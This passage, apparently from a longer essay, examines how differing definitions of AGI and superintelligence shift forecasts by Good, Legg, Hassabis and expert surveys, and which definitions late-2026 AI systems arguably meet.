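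Good's forecast moved later as his standard rose. By 1965 he had defined the ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He seems to have given up his earlier date of 1978 by then, since he expected in the same paper that by about 1980 the feats of people working closely with computers would attract large grants for further development, which nobody would need if the machine already existed.

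Neither forecast came true under any version of Good's standard, because machines in 1978 and 2000 were far below all of them. The choice of definition matters once machines meet some standards but not others, as they do in 2026.

### Legg and the year 2028

Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had first forecast human-level AI for 2028 more than two decades earlier, just after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The earliest detailed version of the forecast is his blog post from the end of 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. In it, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI", with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. His average was 2028 because he thought a long delay more likely than a very early success.

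Legg based this on the growth of computing power and on what neuroscientists were learning about the brain. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that anyone so confident of an 18-year window needed to explain why other experts disagreed. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed both fields, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He was less confident in a 2011 interview, where he gave a 50% chance by 2028 but not 90% until 2050.

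Legg couldn't base the forecast on his own formula for intelligence, since nobody knew what a person would score on it. His phrase "roughly human level" leaves open which humans and which tasks he meant. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

He was more specific in December 2025, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he divided the scale into three levels:

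- *Minimal AGI* can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform.
- *Full AGI* covers the entire range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.
- *Artificial superintelligence* comes after full AGI. Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, a summary of the interview, describes it only as exceeding human capabilities.

Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

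Whether his forecast has stayed the same for a quarter of a century therefore depends on what he originally meant. TIME explained AGI as an AI that can do "practically any cognitive task a human can do". This sounds more like full AGI, since some humans can compose a symphony. If that is what he meant, his date has moved back by three to six years, but if he always had a typical person in mind, it hasn't changed.

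In September 2026 Legg said he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028, according to CNA's report on a *Financial Times* interview. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a 2012 estimate by his co-author Hutter that human-level AI would arrive not much later than the 2030s, assuming software did not lag far behind hardware.

### Dates that moved while the definition stayed put

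Forecast dates also change for reasons other than definition. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis thought AGI could be five to ten years away. By May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030, and later that year he said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He said some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists take the technology seriously, but part of the change in his forecast came from progress with AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

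The AI Futures Project, which forecasts several milestones separately, also moved its dates. One milestone is the *Automated Coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

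These are dates for automating one profession. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (elifland, bhalstead and colleagues, 2025) treats superintelligence as a separate milestone, so quoting 2028 as the group's date for superintelligence is a mistake.

### All tasks and all occupations

A survey of AI researchers published in 2024 shows how much wording can matter even when two questions mean nearly the same thing. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, asked some participants when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when full automation of labour would be reached, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

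*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) quotes the results. The researchers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks, but the chance for all occupations didn't reach 50% until 2116.

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could also do every occupation. Yet the researchers surveyed put the occupation milestone 69 years after the task milestone. They may have pictured separate exercises when asked about tasks and a nurse or a judge when asked about occupations, and a person who imagines a judge will probably name a later year. Neither answer is obviously better, but a newspaper could use the same survey to report that researchers expect machines to outdo people by the middle of this century, or not until the next.

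The two dates also moved by different amounts. In the 2022 round, the medians were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations. In the round a year later, the median was 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations.

A later survey defined its question much more precisely. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a panel about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. Human performance is fixed at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools.

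The question resolves when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists. The median expert put an 80% chance on that happening before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. "AGI by 2050" is a tempting summary, but 2050 applies only to the cases in which AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the panel's medians gives a rough overall chance for each year:

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
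|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057.

A panel vote can also lag behind the arrival of AGI. If Legg is right that sceptics will deny AGI when it arrives, and sceptics make up half the panel, the question stays open until some of them change their minds.

Legg's scale can be used to estimate how much of the gap between his dates and the panel's comes from their different definitions. A system that beats nine professionals out of ten in every desk job is far beyond minimal AGI, but it needn't produce a great symphony, so it should arrive before full AGI. Legg's figures, which put minimal AGI in 2028, imply that it would arrive by about 2034, while the panel's median forecast is 2050. The cost limit and the vote may account for a few of those 16 years. Most of the rest looks like real disagreement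 about how fast AI will improve.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers some evidence about who is more likely to be right, by scoring forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and professional-quality forecasters with strong records in geopolitics underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be too slow, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The institute's own panel also seems to have underestimated progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed four times in five on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Eighteen months of software and test results are a weak guide to 2050, but they count against the later dates.

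### One weak task can cost decades

When AI's abilities are uneven, forecasters can give different dates for superintelligence even if they expect the same future. Suppose they all agree that AI will have overtaken the best people at 60% of cognitive tasks by 2026, at 90% by 2030, at 95% by 2034, and at the last task in 2070. Asked when AI will surpass people at "most" tasks, they'll say it already has. For "virtually all" they'll say 2030 or 2034, depending on how many exceptions they allow, and for "all" they'll say 2070. These answers would still differ if the forecasters had better information about AI.

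Uncertainty makes the difference bigger, because a forecast for "all" is a bet on every task at once. Take 100 tasks, each with a 99% chance of falling to machines by 2040, and suppose the outcomes are independent. The chance that all of them fall is

$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

The chance that AI succeeds at at least 95 of them is more than 99.9%. Two forecasters who agree about every task could therefore disagree about superintelligence by 2040, with one calling it unlikely and the other practically certain. Real tasks aren't independent, since a breakthrough in memory would help with many of them. If success at one task meant success at all of them, both chances would be 99%. The real situation is somewhere between these two cases, and the more uneven AI's abilities turn out to be across tasks, the more the forecast depends on whether the definition includes the word "virtually".

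Under a definition based on average scores, a machine can surpass the best person while doing worse on most tasks. If the person scores 100 on each of five tasks and the machine scores 400, 90, 80, 70 and 60, the machine is ahead with an average of 140. A very large lead on one task can therefore bring forward the date at which machines overtake people "on average" without making them better at anything else.

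Jaggedness also makes old forecasts hard to grade. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this "mostly false" and notes that jagged abilities make it difficult to evaluate. Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during 2025, and the paper marks that forecast false. McLau had named an event that either happened or didn't, but grading Musk's claim requires deciding how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses.

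### The systems of December 2026

The strongest evidence that AI has already surpassed people in some field comes from mathematics. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. McLau had hoped for such a result a year earlier. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. The previous record was four in a year. Most of the AI results didn't come from searching for counterexamples, which made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of the human ones over the past decade.

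Genewein and colleagues list similar examples from other technical work: a formally checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches.

AI has caught up with people at forecasting but hasn't far surpassed them. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. A team usually forecasts better than its members do alone, so the bots may well beat any single professional, as Good's test requires. But their lead over that person can only be about as large as the professional team's, and it is hard to describe such a modest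 lead as "far" surpassing anyone, which Good's definition also requires.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting it right, but they can't check a business strategy or a novel that way. Part of the gap may come from how performance is measured, because a superhuman strategy would be hard to recognise. This makes it less certain how weak AI is at open-ended work, but it doesn't show that AI is good at it.

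In April 2026, according to Tom's Guide, Hassabis said that models still didn't learn continuously from experience, lost track of information over long tasks and made basic errors of logic. Ben Goertzel told Musser (2026), for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that OpenAI's new Astra model did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence against Goertzel's first claim, at least in mathematics.

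The verdicts then depend on the definition:

| Definition | Do the systems of December 2026 meet it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, AGI | Yes, since 2023 | Models do things nobody directly trained them to do |
| Genewein and colleagues, AGI | Arguably | Better than the median person at a great many tasks, but poor at lasting learning |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Not yet | People can still find ordinary tasks that defeat them |
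| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Almost certainly not | Has to beat top professionals in every non-physical occupation |
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | No | A near tie at a single intellectual activity is enough to fail |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Open-ended work is too large to be an exception |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | No | Mathematics is one domain |
| Legg and Hutter | No verdict | No cut-off, and nobody has measured the score |

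The first row comes from a 2023 essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford. Like Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate. He told Musser that the first language models were general, though barely articulate. If generality doesn't require high ability, AGI has existed for several years. By contrast, Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason much better than people despite having read far less, which is close to Chollet's view. By that standard, a model trained on most of the internet would not count as truly intelligent, however well it did in mathematics.

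OpenAI said on 3 September that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with Astra, and two weeks later Legg called such announcements premature. Yet an original proof of a famous conjecture is the sort of exceptional achievement he reserves for full AGI, so by his definitions today's systems have done part of what full AGI requires without having reached minimal AGI. His interval of three to six years between the two makes sense if machines master ordinary abilities before rare ones. But if lasting memory and common sense come last, minimal and full AGI could arrive almost together.

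### Whoever picks the tasks

Aguilera Briones argues that the choice of tasks can decide whether a system counts as AGI before anyone tests it. He writes that performance on a task set "is only as general as the task set". He examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim leaves open which tasks count, how to combine the results and how many successes are enough, so whoever makes it can decide these afterwards.

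He tests the claim against five kinds of definition, using evidence published in 2024 and 2025. The claim holds only under definitions that require better performance than people on some set of tasks. It fails under Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which requires breadth, and under a definition based on the psychology of human intelligence, because the systems were very poor at storing long-term memories. It also fails under Chollet's definition, because the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved only 24% of a hidden set of puzzles that people find easy. Under economic definitions, the claim can't be settled without evidence that machines have actually replaced workers. He also considers the view that the term "AGI" is too empty to allow any verdict.

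Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether other people would score them the same way. Some of the failures may no longer stand, because the evidence is old by the standards of 2026, but his main argument doesn't depend on them. *2025 in AI predictions* includes an example from Victor Taelin, who offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could in a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. By that definition AGI plainly exists, since AI now writes formal proofs of results that nobody had been able to prove.

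Sceptics can choose tasks too. As long as a machine's abilities are uneven, they can deny that it is intelligent by pointing to whatever it does worst, then pick something else once it improves. Musser recalls that people used to redraw the line after every advance, from chess to chatbots. But the choice of tasks decides the verdict only when a machine is ahead at some tasks and behind at others, as the systems of 2026 are.

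One remedy is to fix the tasks before anyone sees the results. Aguilera Briones asks for rules that apply any later change only to future tests. Legg's proposed test for minimal AGI goes further and lets the machine's opponents choose tasks. After the machine has passed a broad set of typical human tasks, teams of people get full access to it and spend months looking for an ordinary task it can't do. It qualifies if they find none. This would stop a company from passing by choosing favourable tasks, but someone would still have to decide which of the teams' finds count as ordinary tasks, and a determined team might never agree that it had run out of things to try.

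The right definition also depends on what a forecast is for. Aguilera Briones points out that a regulator who wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, while a court deciding whether a contract's AGI clause has taken effect should not. A regulator who waited for a machine to pass Good's test would learn very late that AI could find a thousand flaws in an operating system. For early warning, a forecast of when AI will gain that particular ability is more useful than any date for superintelligence.
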